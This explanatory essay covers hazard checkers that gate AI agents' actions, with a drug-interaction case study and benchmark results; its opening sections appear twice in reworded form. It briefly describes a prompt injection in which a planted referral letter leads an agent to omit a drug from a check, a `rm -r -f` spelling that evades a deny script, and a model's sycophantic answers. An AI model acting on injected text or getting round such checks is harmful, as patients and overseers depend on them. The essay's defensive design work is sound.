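# Checking AI agents' actions against external databases and rules of domain hazards

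## What is a hazard checker, and what does it do when an agent acts?

A hazard checker is software that compares an action with stored knowledge about danger and returns a verdict. Hospitals and pharmacies have long used such programs to catch harmful drug combinations, and engineers and banks use similar ones to check server configurations and payments. AI agents now use these checkers too. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software or equipment. Each command, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for instance an ordering tool with a drug, a dose and a patient number. The model only writes the call, which ordinary software around the model then executes.

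A checker can run after a model has written a tool call's arguments and before the system processes the call, as in the check that Anthropic's documentation describes for Claude Code, its coding agent. Without a check at this point, many tools execute any well-formed call. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran an agent built on gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, as a simulated airline's customer-service clerk. The model had instructions to follow the airline's policy document, but some of the booking tools did not enforce the policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

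An agent could also rely on its language model instead of a checker. Training on large amounts of text about drugs, chemicals and servers has stored some of that information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This knowledge is broad and extends to cases that nobody has put into a table, but nobody can look up an entry in the weights. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) gives this as a reason for building a separate knowledge base for pharmacists, because a conclusion drawn from a model's weights has no source document that a pharmacist can check.

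The maintainers of an outside source can change its entries one at a time. For example, the FDA's 2019 version of the US label for simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, listed the antibiotic telithromycin among the drugs that patients must not take with it, but the August 2023 version does not. Anyone can compare the two, and a checker that loads the new list applies it from then on. The checker stays current only if someone keeps loading new versions. Every page of the FDA's own file of the 2023 label has a footer warning that it may not be the latest.

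Four kinds of hazard checker matter for agents. Drug-interaction databases list pairs and groups of medicines that harm patients when taken together. Chemical compatibility tables list substances that must not be mixed, such as hydrochloric acid and bleach. Infrastructure policy linters read the text files used to create servers, networks and permissions, and flag dangerous settings before anyone applies them. Compliance rule engines check payments and other transactions against limits, blocklists and legal requirements.

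### One order, five steps

A hypothetical 71-year-old patient takes 40 mg of simvastatin every evening. She develops a chest infection, and an agent that drafts prescriptions for her clinic is about to order the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, the enzyme that normally breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood, where it can damage muscle. In its worst form, rhabdomyolysis, this damage can injure the kidneys and, in rare cases, kill the patient.

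A checker must complete five steps to catch this order. HL7, which writes the standards hospital systems use to exchange data, describes how such a checker works in *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a guide it released for trial use on 17 June 2026 (Laakso, 2026, *STU Publication of HL7 FHIR® Implementation Guide*).

The checker must first identify the things that the action names. The drug order may contain a brand name, a generic name or a misspelling, so real systems translate drug names into codes from a shared catalogue, such as the American RxNorm. They must do the same for the patient's medication list, where simvastatin may appear as Zocor or as part of a combination tablet with ezetimibe, another cholesterol drug. If the software does not break that tablet down into its two ingredients, later steps cannot catch a hazard involving simvastatin.

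The checker then looks for a hazard rule, a stored entry that covers what it has recognised. For this patient the rule comes from the drug's label, the FDA's *ZOCOR® (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, which forbids simvastatin together with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors. Because the rule covers a class of drugs, someone has to list the members. The label's summary of contraindications mentions "macrolide antibiotics", the chemical family of clarithromycin. Its detailed interaction table narrows this to select macrolides and gives erythromycin and clarithromycin as examples. Azithromycin is also a macrolide, but it does not inhibit CYP3A4 (Patel, Shariff and colleagues, 2013, *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription*). A programmer who worked from the summary alone could therefore write a rule that blocks a harmless order for azithromycin.

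The third step fetches the state, meaning the facts about this patient needed to apply the rule. Here the checker needs to know whether she currently takes simvastatin. It doesn't need the dose, because Malone, Horn and colleagues count any dose of simvastatin as a likely cause of side effects in *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, a decision table for this combination. For atorvastatin, a related drug, they set a threshold of 20 mg a day, so a checker would also need the dose. In the HL7 design, the health record system sends the patient's prescriptions, dispensing records and diagnoses along with the request, and the checker queries the record for whatever is missing.

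Record systems sometimes withhold facts from a checker on purpose. HL7's guide gives the example of a patient who has allowed only her mental health provider to see her antidepressant prescription. When another clinician orders warfarin, a blood thinner, the record system withholds the antidepressant from the checker, so no alert about it appears. The guide recommends withholding such entries from checkers unless the hospital has a special procedure for overriding the patient's wishes.

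With the things, the rule and the state in hand, the checker computes a verdict. In *LabGuard*, a system that guards laboratory robots, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) write this step as a function:

v = E(rule, s, a), with v ∈ {pass, modify, block}

where *s* is the current state and *a* is the proposed action. The rule itself has fields for the type of hazard, the substances, the actions to which it applies, the condition to test, the severity and the response. The rule that keeps hydrochloric acid away from sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, and its condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. For the patient, the same form gives: substances, simvastatin and any strong CYP3A4 inhibitor; action, a new order for either; condition, the other is active; severity, high. She takes simvastatin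 and the order is for clarithromycin, so the rule fires.

When the checker finds a hazard, it can log the event and let the order run, warn the agent or a clinician, ask a person to approve, modify the order, or block it. Modifying the order suits this patient well. The label's instruction is to suspend simvastatin during the antibiotic course if the antibiotic is unavoidable, and Malone and colleagues suggest either that or a switch to a statin that does not depend on CYP3A4. Since a clinician may prefer either option, HL7's design returns "cards", short messages with suggested actions to accept or dismiss. An agent can receive the same information as text. In Reddy and colleagues' airline experiment, when a call was rejected, the model received a structured reason instead of the tool's result and could then plan again.

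How forcefully a checker should respond depends on how severe and how common the harm is. Patel and colleagues studied some 140,000 older people in Ontario who were already taking statins that CYP3A4 breaks down. Roughly half started clarithromycin or erythromycin, and the rest started azithromycin. Journal Watch's *Statin Toxicity Associated with CYP3A4-Inhibiting Antibiotics* (2013) reports that within 30 days the first group's absolute risk of hospital admission with rhabdomyolysis was 0.02 percentage points higher, about one extra admission in 5,000 patients. Its risk of death from any cause was 0.25 points higher, or one extra death in 400. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, though Patel and colleagues also warned that the hospital codes probably missed cases of rhabdomyolysis. A hard block looks severe for risks this small,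 but a short pause in the statin does little harm because the drug works over years. It seems right to me for the checker to block the agent's action and suggest the pause as the way to proceed, rather than simply refuse.

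## What is a hazard checker, and what does it do when an agent acts?

A hazard checker is software that compares an action with stored knowledge about hazards and returns a verdict. Hospitals and pharmacies have long used such programs to catch harmful drug combinations, and engineers and banks run similar ones on server configurations and payments. AI agents are a new kind of user for these checkers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software or equipment. Each command is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as an ordering tool with a drug, a dose and a patient number. The model writes the call, and ordinary software around the model executes it.

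A checker can run after an agent writes an action and before the system executes it. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a check that runs after the model writes a tool call's arguments and before the system processes the call. Such a checker is a gate if every relevant action must pass it. A consulted checker is one the agent can choose whether to call, such as the drug-interaction tool of the medical agent in *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026).

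Without a check, many tools execute any well-formed call. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an agent as a customer-service clerk for a simulated airline, using gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The agent had instructions to follow the airline's written policy, but some of the booking tools did not enforce it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

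An agent could also rely on its model instead of a checker. Training on text about drugs, chemicals and servers stores some of that information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This knowledge is broad and extends to cases that nobody has put into a table, but nobody can look up an entry in the weights. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) gives this as a reason for building a separate knowledge base for pharmacists, who cannot trace a conclusion from a model's weights back to a source document.

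The maintainers of an outside source can change its entries one at a time. For example, the 2019 US label for simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, listed the antibiotic telithromycin among the drugs that patients must not take with it, but the August 2023 version no longer does. Anyone can compare the two versions, which are on file at the FDA, the US drug regulator. A checker applies the new list once someone loads it, but that list may also be out of date. Every page of the FDA's file of the 2023 label has a footer saying that it may not be the latest version.

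Four kinds of hazard checker matter for agents. Drug-interaction databases list pairs and groups of medicines that harm patients when taken together. Chemical compatibility tables list substances that must not be mixed. Infrastructure policy linters scan the text files used to create servers, networks and permissions, and flag dangerous settings before anyone applies them. Compliance rule engines check payments and other transactions against limits, blocklists and legal requirements.

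### One order, five steps

An agent that drafts prescriptions for a clinic might be about to order the antibiotic clarithromycin for a 71-year-old woman with a chest infection. She already takes 40 mg of simvastatin every evening. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, the enzyme that normally breaks simvastatin down, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can damage muscle. In the worst form, rhabdomyolysis, the muscle breakdown can injure the kidneys and in rare cases kill the patient.

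A checker has to complete five steps to catch this order. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging data between hospital systems, describes the mechanism in *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a guide published as a trial-use standard on 17 June 2026 (Laakso, 2026, *STU Publication of HL7 FHIR® Implementation Guide*).

The checker must first work out which things the action names. The order may contain a brand name, a generic name or a misspelling, so real systems translate drug names into codes from a shared catalogue, such as RxNorm in the United States. They must do the same for the patient's medication list, where simvastatin may appear as Zocor or inside a combination tablet with ezetimibe, another cholesterol drug. If the software does not resolve that tablet into its two ingredients, no later step can correct the omission.

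Then the checker looks for a hazard rule, a stored entry that covers what it has recognised. For this patient the rule comes from the drug's label, the FDA's *ZOCOR® (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, which rules out taking simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors. Because the rule covers a class of drugs, someone has to list the drugs in that class. The label's short list of contraindications includes "macrolide antibiotics", the chemical family of clarithromycin, but its detailed interaction table narrows this to select macrolides, with erythromycin and clarithromycin as examples. Azithromycin is also a macrolide, but it does not inhibit CYP3A4, as Patel, Shariff and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription*. A programmer who worked from the short list alone could therefore write a rule that stops a harmless order for azithromycin.

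The third step fetches the state, meaning the facts about the patient needed to apply the rule. Here the checker needs to find out whether she currently takes simvastatin. Her dose doesn't matter, because Malone, Horn and colleagues expect side effects at any dose of simvastatin in their decision table for this combination, *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*. For atorvastatin, a related drug, they set a threshold of 20 mg a day, so the checker would need the dose as well as the drug's name. In the HL7 design, the health record system sends the patient's prescriptions, dispensing records and diagnoses with the request, and the checker queries the record if they do not arrive.

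Record systems sometimes withhold facts from a checker on purpose. HL7's guide gives the example of a patient who lets only her mental health provider see her antidepressant prescription. When another clinician orders warfarin, a blood thinner, the record system withholds the antidepressant from the checker, so the clinician gets no alert about it. The guide recommends withholding such entries from checkers unless the hospital has a special procedure for overriding the restriction.

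With the things, the rule and the state in hand, the checker computes a verdict. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, a system that guards laboratory robots, write this step as a function:

v = E(rule, s, a), with v one of pass, modify or block

where *s* is the current state and *a* is the proposed action. Each rule has fields for the type of hazard, the substances, the actions to which it applies, the condition to test, the severity and the response. Their rule that keeps hydrochloric acid away from sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, and its condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. The patient's case fits the same form. The substances are simvastatin and any strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, the action is a new order for one of them, and the condition is that she is already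 taking the other. She is, so the rule fires.

The checker can then log the event and let the order run, warn the agent or a clinician, ask a person to approve, modify the order, or block it. Modification suits this patient well. If the antibiotic is unavoidable, the remedy on the FDA label is to suspend simvastatin during the course. Malone and colleagues suggest either that or switching to a statin that does not depend on CYP3A4. Because a clinician may prefer either option, HL7's design returns "cards", short messages with suggested actions to accept or dismiss. An agent can receive the same information as text. In the airline experiment of Reddy and colleagues, when a call was rejected, the model received a structured reason in place of the tool's result and could then plan again.

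How forcefully a checker responds should depend on how severe and how common the harm is. Patel and colleagues studied some 140,000 older people in Ontario who were already taking statins that CYP3A4 breaks down. Roughly half started clarithromycin or erythromycin, and the rest started azithromycin. According to Journal Watch's *Statin Toxicity Associated with CYP3A4-Inhibiting Antibiotics* (2013), the absolute risk of hospital admission with rhabdomyolysis within 30 days was 0.02 percentage points higher in the first group, or about one extra admission in 5,000 patients. Deaths from any cause were 0.25 points higher, or one in 400. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but Patel and colleagues also warned that their rhabdomyolysis figure may be too low because hospital codes missed cases. Pausing a statin for a week or two hardly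 matters because the drug works over years, so a block that suggests the pause is probably the right design for an agent, even though a hard block looks severe for risks this small. A block without that suggestion could leave the infection untreated.

### How many dangers get through

Coverage is the share of truly dangerous actions that a checker flags. Each step depends on the one before it, so coverage is the product of the steps' success rates. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that 1,000 dangerous orders reach a checker with the following success rates, each calculated only from the orders that the previous step handled correctly.

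| Step | Success rate | Dangerous orders still on course for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The checker recognises the drugs | 0.95 | 950 |
| A rule for the danger exists | 0.80 | 760 |
| The checker has the state that the rule needs | 0.90 | 684 |
| The verdict is right | 0.95 | 650 |

Coverage is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65, so about 350 of the 1,000 orders pass without a flag, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Missing rules account for 190 of those. Perfect recognition would raise coverage only to 68%, while increasing the share of dangers with a rule from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise it to 73%. Coverage can't exceed 80% while a fifth of the dangers have no rule, however much the other three steps improve.

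Each rate has to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, which is easy to get wrong when the rates come from separate tests. Unusual drugs are probably both the hardest to recognise and the most likely to lack a rule. If all the unrecognised drugs also lacked rules, recognition and rules together would miss 20% of the dangers, but multiplying 0.95 by 0.80 would give a loss of 24%.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has a teaching example that reduces the whole chain to a few lines. A script reads each deletion command the agent proposes and denies it if it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Writing the command as `rm -r -f` has the same effect but doesn't contain that string, so the recognition step misses it. The script also doesn't fetch any state, so it would stop the agent from using `rm -rf` on a scratch folder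 that the agent itself had made a minute earlier.

That second error is a false alarm, a flag or block on a safe action. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms because safe actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If, again with invented numbers, 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous, a checker with 65% coverage flags 65 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe orders, it raises 495 false alarms, and nearly nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

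Real drug-interaction alerts also include false alarms. HL7's guide attributes this to rules that compare pairs of drugs and ignore everything else about the patient, and it cites research in which clinicians ignored about 90% of the alerts. That figure is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the ignored alerts were surely correct and the clinician had already planned for the interaction. But it does mean that coverage overstates protection when a checker only warns. Rules that use the patient's state can help. In a test on past patient records, eight such rules showed the potential to cut interrupting alerts by more than half. False-alarm rates also vary between rules in the same checker. When Reddy and colleagues audited their airline gates, one had been right in all 161 of its rejections and another in only 5%.

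A checker returns a no-match result when it finds no applicable rule. The action may still be unsafe, because the checker may not have recognised the drug, or nobody may have written the rule or studied the drug pair. Designers often fail to distinguish a no-match result from evidence of safety. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), an auditing agent searches the web for bans and withdrawals of a drug that another agent has proposed. If it finds none, the specified output is the status "SAFE" with the reason "No withdrawal status found." The drug-interaction checker in *DART* (2025) grades as "absent" both pairs with no known interaction and pairs whose interaction has no clinical importance.

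### Expert systems

Researchers ran into the same difficulties with expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the early 1970s, asked a physician a series of questions and recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, reported that it scored better than practising physicians and as well as experts in bacterial disease. Collecting rules from experts was slow. Harry Pople spent years interviewing a single physician, Jack Myers, for the knowledge base of CADUCEUS, a later system for internal medicine. The rules also went out of date. MYCIN predated the discovery of the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, and it returned "unrecognized response" for any new organism. McCarthy called such programs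 brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect when a case lay outside it. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline, although the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well provided that its user had common sense and understood the program's limits.

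## How far can a model's own knowledge of hazards be trusted?

A language model's knowledge is far broader than MYCIN's rules were, so a developer might ask whether an agent needs a separate table of hazards. Most of the relevant tests involve medicines.

### Drug interactions from memory

Wolters Kluwer, which sells drug databases, promotes one for AI agents by claiming that general-purpose AI identifies drug interactions with 54.7% accuracy. The company does not name the model it means. The figure comes from *Large language models management of medications* by Henry, Xu and colleagues, who queried GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. OpenAI has since superseded that model.

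Henry and colleagues wrote 83 lists of three to six medicines, each with at most one interacting pair. They gave GPT-4o each list five times and asked it to name the pair or answer "No interaction". On average, 54.7% of its answers were right. Always answering "No interaction" would have scored 29%, since 24 of the lists had no interacting pair. The correct answers came from Lexicomp, Wolters Kluwer's interaction database, so the test measured how often GPT-4o agreed with Lexicomp and could not reveal Lexicomp's mistakes.

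Interactions are harder to find in longer drug lists because the number of pairs grows quickly. Four drugs make 6 pairs, six make 15, and fifteen make 105. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B, all now superseded, on 750 pharmacist-checked cases. When choosing which of two drugs interacted with a third, the models were right 82% to 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When finding the one interacting pair among four to six drugs, they were right 69% to 80% of the time. These lists were shorter than those of hospital inpatients, who typically take seven to fifteen drugs.

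A model's performance can also depend on how explicitly the text states a risk. *RxSafeBench* (2025) contains 2,443 simulated consultations in which a model must pick the most suitable medicine. The models struggled most when the conversation only implied a contraindication or interaction.

Results on real patient records are more mixed. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, found that their main system flagged every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who had none. But it identified all the problems and the right remedies for only 47% of patients. It would therefore be decent at flagging patients for review but poor at deciding what to change. An agent needs to know which drug to stop, so the second result matters more here.

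Newer models still make basic errors. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. The sheets never show the drug's generic name, so the model has to supply it. Most medication fabrications were wrong generic names, and wholly invented drugs were less common. GPT-5.6 produced 600 medication fabrications in about 600 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced fewer and Claude Opus 5 produced more. If an agent passes a wrong ingredient to an interaction database, it will get a correct answer about the wrong drug, so the check fails at the first of the checker's five steps.

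*MARD* (2026) tested a different skill, predicting the mechanism by which two drugs interact, on about 500 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task beat GPT-4o throughout. Against the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it tied on two sets of pairs and won narrowly on a third, but that win disappears after correction for the number of comparisons. Sonnet 4.6, with large-scale general training, therefore did about as well as the small specialized model.

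### Uses are easier than warnings

*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these errors. The researchers wrote five-option questions about 600 approved uses of drugs and 600 contraindications, which are conditions that make a drug dangerous to take. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on uses rose with model size from 31.5% to 49.8%, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%. Guessing would give 20%.

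The gap between questions about uses and questions about contraindications remained when the wrong options were closely related diseases and the models could decline to answer. Granite-3.1-8B, for example, correctly answered 59% of the questions about uses and 13% of those about contraindications. It declined to answer about two-thirds of the contraindication questions, which is at least safer than guessing.

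Rayeed and colleagues trace this to the models' training text. For the same 574 drugs, Wikipedia mentions about 20% of the sampled uses but only 10% of the sampled contraindications, and abstracts of medical papers show a similar gap. FDA labels mention both about equally often. More parameters cannot recover a fact that the training text rarely contains. The evidence is correlational because developers do not publish their training data. The tested models are also small, and frontier models have probably trained on many more drug labels, so the flat line may not extend to them.

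### Laboratories and infrastructure code

Outside medicine, *LabSafety Bench*, first released in 2024, includes a test in which models must identify the hazards in realistic laboratory scenarios. No model scored above 70% on this test, although the better ones did well on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. The scenario test is closer to the situation of an agent running an experiment, because the agent gets no list of options.

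*GenSIaC* (2025) covers security weaknesses in infrastructure code, the files that policy linters scan. In its main result, extra training on examples of such weaknesses raised the F1 score from 0.303 to 0.858. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed weaknesses and false alarms. The models could evidently learn to spot the weaknesses, but their general training had not taught them to do so reliably. Newer models have since replaced those used in both benchmarks.

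### Giving the model something to look up

Henry and colleagues also ran their 83 lists through a version of GPT-4o that could search the web once before answering. Average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 69.2%, but accuracy on harmless lists fell sharply. The table gives the median share of correct answers over the five attempts.

| Lexicomp's verdict on the list | Lists | GPT-4o alone | With one web search |
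|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the patient | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Consider changing the treatment | 23 | 80% | 100% |
| Avoid the combination | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| No interaction | 24 | 100% | 40% |

GPT-4o cleared 15 of the 24 harmless lists on all five attempts without search, but only 2 with search. Henry and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to give the answer that a question seems to invite. Another possible cause is that a search for almost any two drugs turns up a page that mentions some interaction. Either way, a checker that behaved like this would give a clinic many false alarms.

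*DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 141 questions from a preparation course for the US pharmacist exam, and gave five of them a more controlled reference than web search. OpenAI's o3 model picked three to six key terms from each question, a commercial drug assistant called Medical Chat returned up to 200 words of evidence, and the tested model answered with that text in its prompt. All five scored higher with this evidence, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 46% to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro from 75% to 84%.

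However, o3 scored 89% on the same questions unaided and Medical Chat scored 85%, so both outscored every model they helped. The gains may partly come from weak models copying strong ones. GPT-5 scored 92% alone, and Kazemzadeh and colleagues did not test whether the evidence would have raised or lowered its score.

*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most dramatic result, from DrugGPT, a system connected to Drugs.com, the UK health service's website and PubMed, an index of medical papers. On 1,000 yes/no questions about drug pairs, DrugGPT scored 97.1%, against 62.8% for GPT-4 and 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus, both long superseded. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the databases, because DrugGPT also had its own prompt tuning and divided the work between three models. The questions came from DDI-Corpus, a collection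 that Blotske and colleagues criticise for errors such as listing warfarin and Coumadin, which are the same drug, as unrelated. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, DrugGPT led Claude 3 Opus by only 88.2% to 86.8%.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *TxAgent* by training an 8-billion-parameter model to use 211 tools that query FDA labels and other biomedical sources. It answered 92.1% of open-ended drug questions correctly, against 66.3% for GPT-4o. Again, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the special training from that of the tools. But performance dropped when Gao and colleagues replaced the real tools with a language model that imitated them, so the databases did contribute something. They contributed less when the agent could not tell which drug to look up. On questions that replaced the drug's name with a description, TxAgent scored 56.5%, about 8 points ahead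 of GPT-4o.

*MedAI* (Cofala, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of retrieved evidence by giving a range of models the same text. TxAgent had retrieved this text in one run on 459 questions from CURE-Bench, a competition for agents that reason about treatments. Models generally did worse without the text, and even models with 4 billion parameters scored well with it. But only the GPT-OSS models, OpenAI's open-weight family, beat TxAgent, so performance also depended on which model used the text.

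Retrieval also failed at times. Cofala and colleagues observed TxAgent repeating calls because it had misnamed a parameter, and picking the wrong tool when a better one was on its shortlist. *CureAgent* (2025) reports that open models without training on the CURE-Bench tools often failed to reach the evidence at all. The next section covers the separate problem of whether an agent calls a tool to begin with.

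Rayeed and colleagues measured what happens when the lookup succeeds but the source lacks the answer, which is another case of the coverage problem. They gave three models a passage from either general prose or the drug's FDA label. On 135 contraindication questions where the label named the condition, switching from prose to the label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the 211 where the label did not name it, accuracy fell from 17.1% to about 12%. Over all 346 questions, that works out to a rise from about 26% to 29%.

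The part of the label that a developer loads also matters. The "Contraindications" section listed only 2.6% of the sampled contraindications, while the whole label listed 22.9%. Most of the others on the label were in the warnings and in the section on specific groups of patients. Some contraindications were not found on the label because the reference list often gives a specific subtype of a disease where the label gives the broader condition.

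### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a model matched a database on average, the database would still be worth keeping, partly because its maintainers can update it after the model's training ends. Gao and colleagues asked TxAgent about Bizengri, a cancer drug that the FDA approved in December 2024, a year after its base model's training data ends. TxAgent fetched the approved uses from the FDA's records. Any model with web search can also look up newer information, but a curated source has someone whose job is to keep it current. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles went without an update for a year after an FDA safety warning.

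Repeatability is a stronger reason to use external checks, but only for some designs. A program that applies a fixed rule to fixed inputs returns the same verdict every time. When Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question five times, it gave more than one answer for 33 of their 83 lists. With web search it still did so for 28, so access to a reference source made its answers only slightly more consistent. Lowering the randomness setting from the default used in that study would reduce the variation. It would not remove the sensitivity to presentation that Cofala and colleagues found, where reordering the answer options generally lowered accuracy. To get repeatable verdicts, a developer has to have a program compute them, with the model at most supplying the inputs.

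A repeatable checker can also give the same wrong answer every time. Blotske and colleagues note that standard interaction software finds every interaction in its own database, which is true almost by definition. It also misses the same interactions every time. A tester who finds a missed interaction can add the missing rule and confirm that the fix works, but nobody can do that with a single fact in a model's weights.

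How much an external check helps an auditor also depends on its design. When a rule fires, an auditor can find the entry, its version and its source. In DrugRAG, an auditor can trace an answer only as far as a 200-word summary that another AI product assembled from several sources. TxAgent records more, including each tool call and the text it returned, but this shows only what the model received, not what it used. In Rayeed's test, the models still failed 44% of the contraindication questions whose answer was in the label, so an auditor who saw only that the agent had opened the right label would be too confident in its answer.

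The last reason is that attackers can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and patient notes that agents read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a referral letter for the patient on simvastatin falsely claims that a specialist has approved adding clarithromycin. The letter might sway a model's judgment, but it can't change the rules in an interaction database.

That protection covers the rule but not the facts fed into it. If the agent supplies the medication list, a planted sentence can persuade it to leave out simvastatin, and the check will pass even though the database is intact. A checker that fetches the list from the health record itself prevents this, unless the attacker can also write to the record. Open web search is more exposed, since anyone can publish a page. These points are inferred from how the parts connect, and none of the experiments above measured them.

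### Stronger models and the gap

Kazemzadeh's results are also the best evidence that databases will matter less for accuracy as models improve. Unaided scores ranged from 46% for the two smallest models to 92% for GPT-5. The lookup helped one of the lowest-scoring models most, raising its score by 21 points, while the two Gemini models gained 7 and 9. If the trend continued, the strongest models would gain almost nothing. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared models with clinical pharmacists on 14 common types of prescription error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 led the other models, and extra training brought a mid-tier model level with leading ones on short-answer questions.

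Exam scores are a poor guide to this skill. GPT-4o scored 81% on Kazemzadeh's exam questions but 54.7% on Henry's medicine lists, though the tests differ in more than difficulty. GPT-5's 92% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a fifteen-drug list, and the wrong generic names in *RxScribe Bench* came from models newer than GPT-5.

A convincing test would run one current model on the same cases with and without the database. Pharmacists would have to decide the correct answers without treating that database as the authority, because otherwise it would automatically score best, as Lexicomp did. The cases should include long medication lists, rare and newly approved drugs, and harmless orders in realistic proportions. The main measure would be how many hazards the database catches that the model misses. If that number fell close to zero, including for the rare drugs, and the model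 raised no more false alarms than the database, the accuracy gap would have closed.

The newest model in the with-and-without comparisons above is Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, so this is still an open question for 2026 models. Each new model would also need its own check, because it may answer differently from earlier models about any drug.

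## How is a checker connected to an agent, and does the agent use it?

A hazard database can help prevent harm that a model overlooks only if the system checks it before the harm occurs. A developer can let the agent decide when to call a checker, require actions to pass a check before the agent takes them, test a whole plan before it runs, or review the work afterwards.

| Place | Who triggers it | What it can see | What happens after a refusal |
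|---|---|---|---|
| Tool the agent may consult | The agent, if it chooses to | Only what the agent sends | The agent reads a warning and can go ahead anyway |
| Gate before each state-changing call | The software that executes tool calls | The proposed call and any state the gate can fetch | The call does not run, and the agent receives an error |
| Test on a whole plan | The software that executes the plan | All the planned steps together | No step runs, and the agent revises the plan |
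| Review afterwards | A script that runs when the agent finishes | The finished work | The findings go back to the agent for another attempt |

A consulted checker is the easiest to add because it requires no changes to the tools that carry out actions. For example, developers can add a drug-data server to an agent's list of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. But the server can check only the medications that the agent sends.

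A gate needs a point that every call passes through. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a gate to a simulated airline by overriding just the one function that already handled all the tool calls. The new version checks each call that would change data against 16 rules and the current database.

How much a gate can enforce depends on what it can read. In a hand count of the requirements in two customer-service policies, *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that a gate that read only a call's arguments could enforce 14 of the airline's 43 requirements and none of the retailer's 28. Nearly all of the retailer's requirements depend on what the customer said or on a record the agent should have read first.

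Testing a whole plan can reveal conflicts between steps. Suppose a laboratory agent's ten-step plan adds bleach to a flask in step 2 and acid to the same flask in step 7. A gate would stop step 7 with the experiment half done, while a test of the plan would find the conflict before step 1. Terraform, a program that creates cloud infrastructure from text files, computes a plan before it changes anything, and *TerraProbe* (2026) recommends that teams use this plan to decide whether to accept a model's repairs. But agents choose many of their operations as they gather information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the plan is therefore often incomplete when someone approves it.

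A review afterwards suits work that has not taken effect yet, such as infrastructure files awaiting deployment. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), models had one chance to revise their files after receiving the output of two scanners, Trivy and Checkov. They could act on Trivy's findings, which named the affected resource and the severity, but could not reliably fix Checkov's, which often called for new encryption, permissions or logging. In *TerraProbe*, 43.5% of the intended fixes also produced new findings, so the script has to scan the whole configuration again after each repair.

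*Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes a clean failure, in which the system refuses the action or the action has no effect, from a silent failure, in which the action takes effect with the wrong result. A check before execution can turn some silent failures into clean ones. A review after execution can find a silent failure, but it may come too late to undo it, for example when a patient has already swallowed the wrong dose.

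### When the agent may choose

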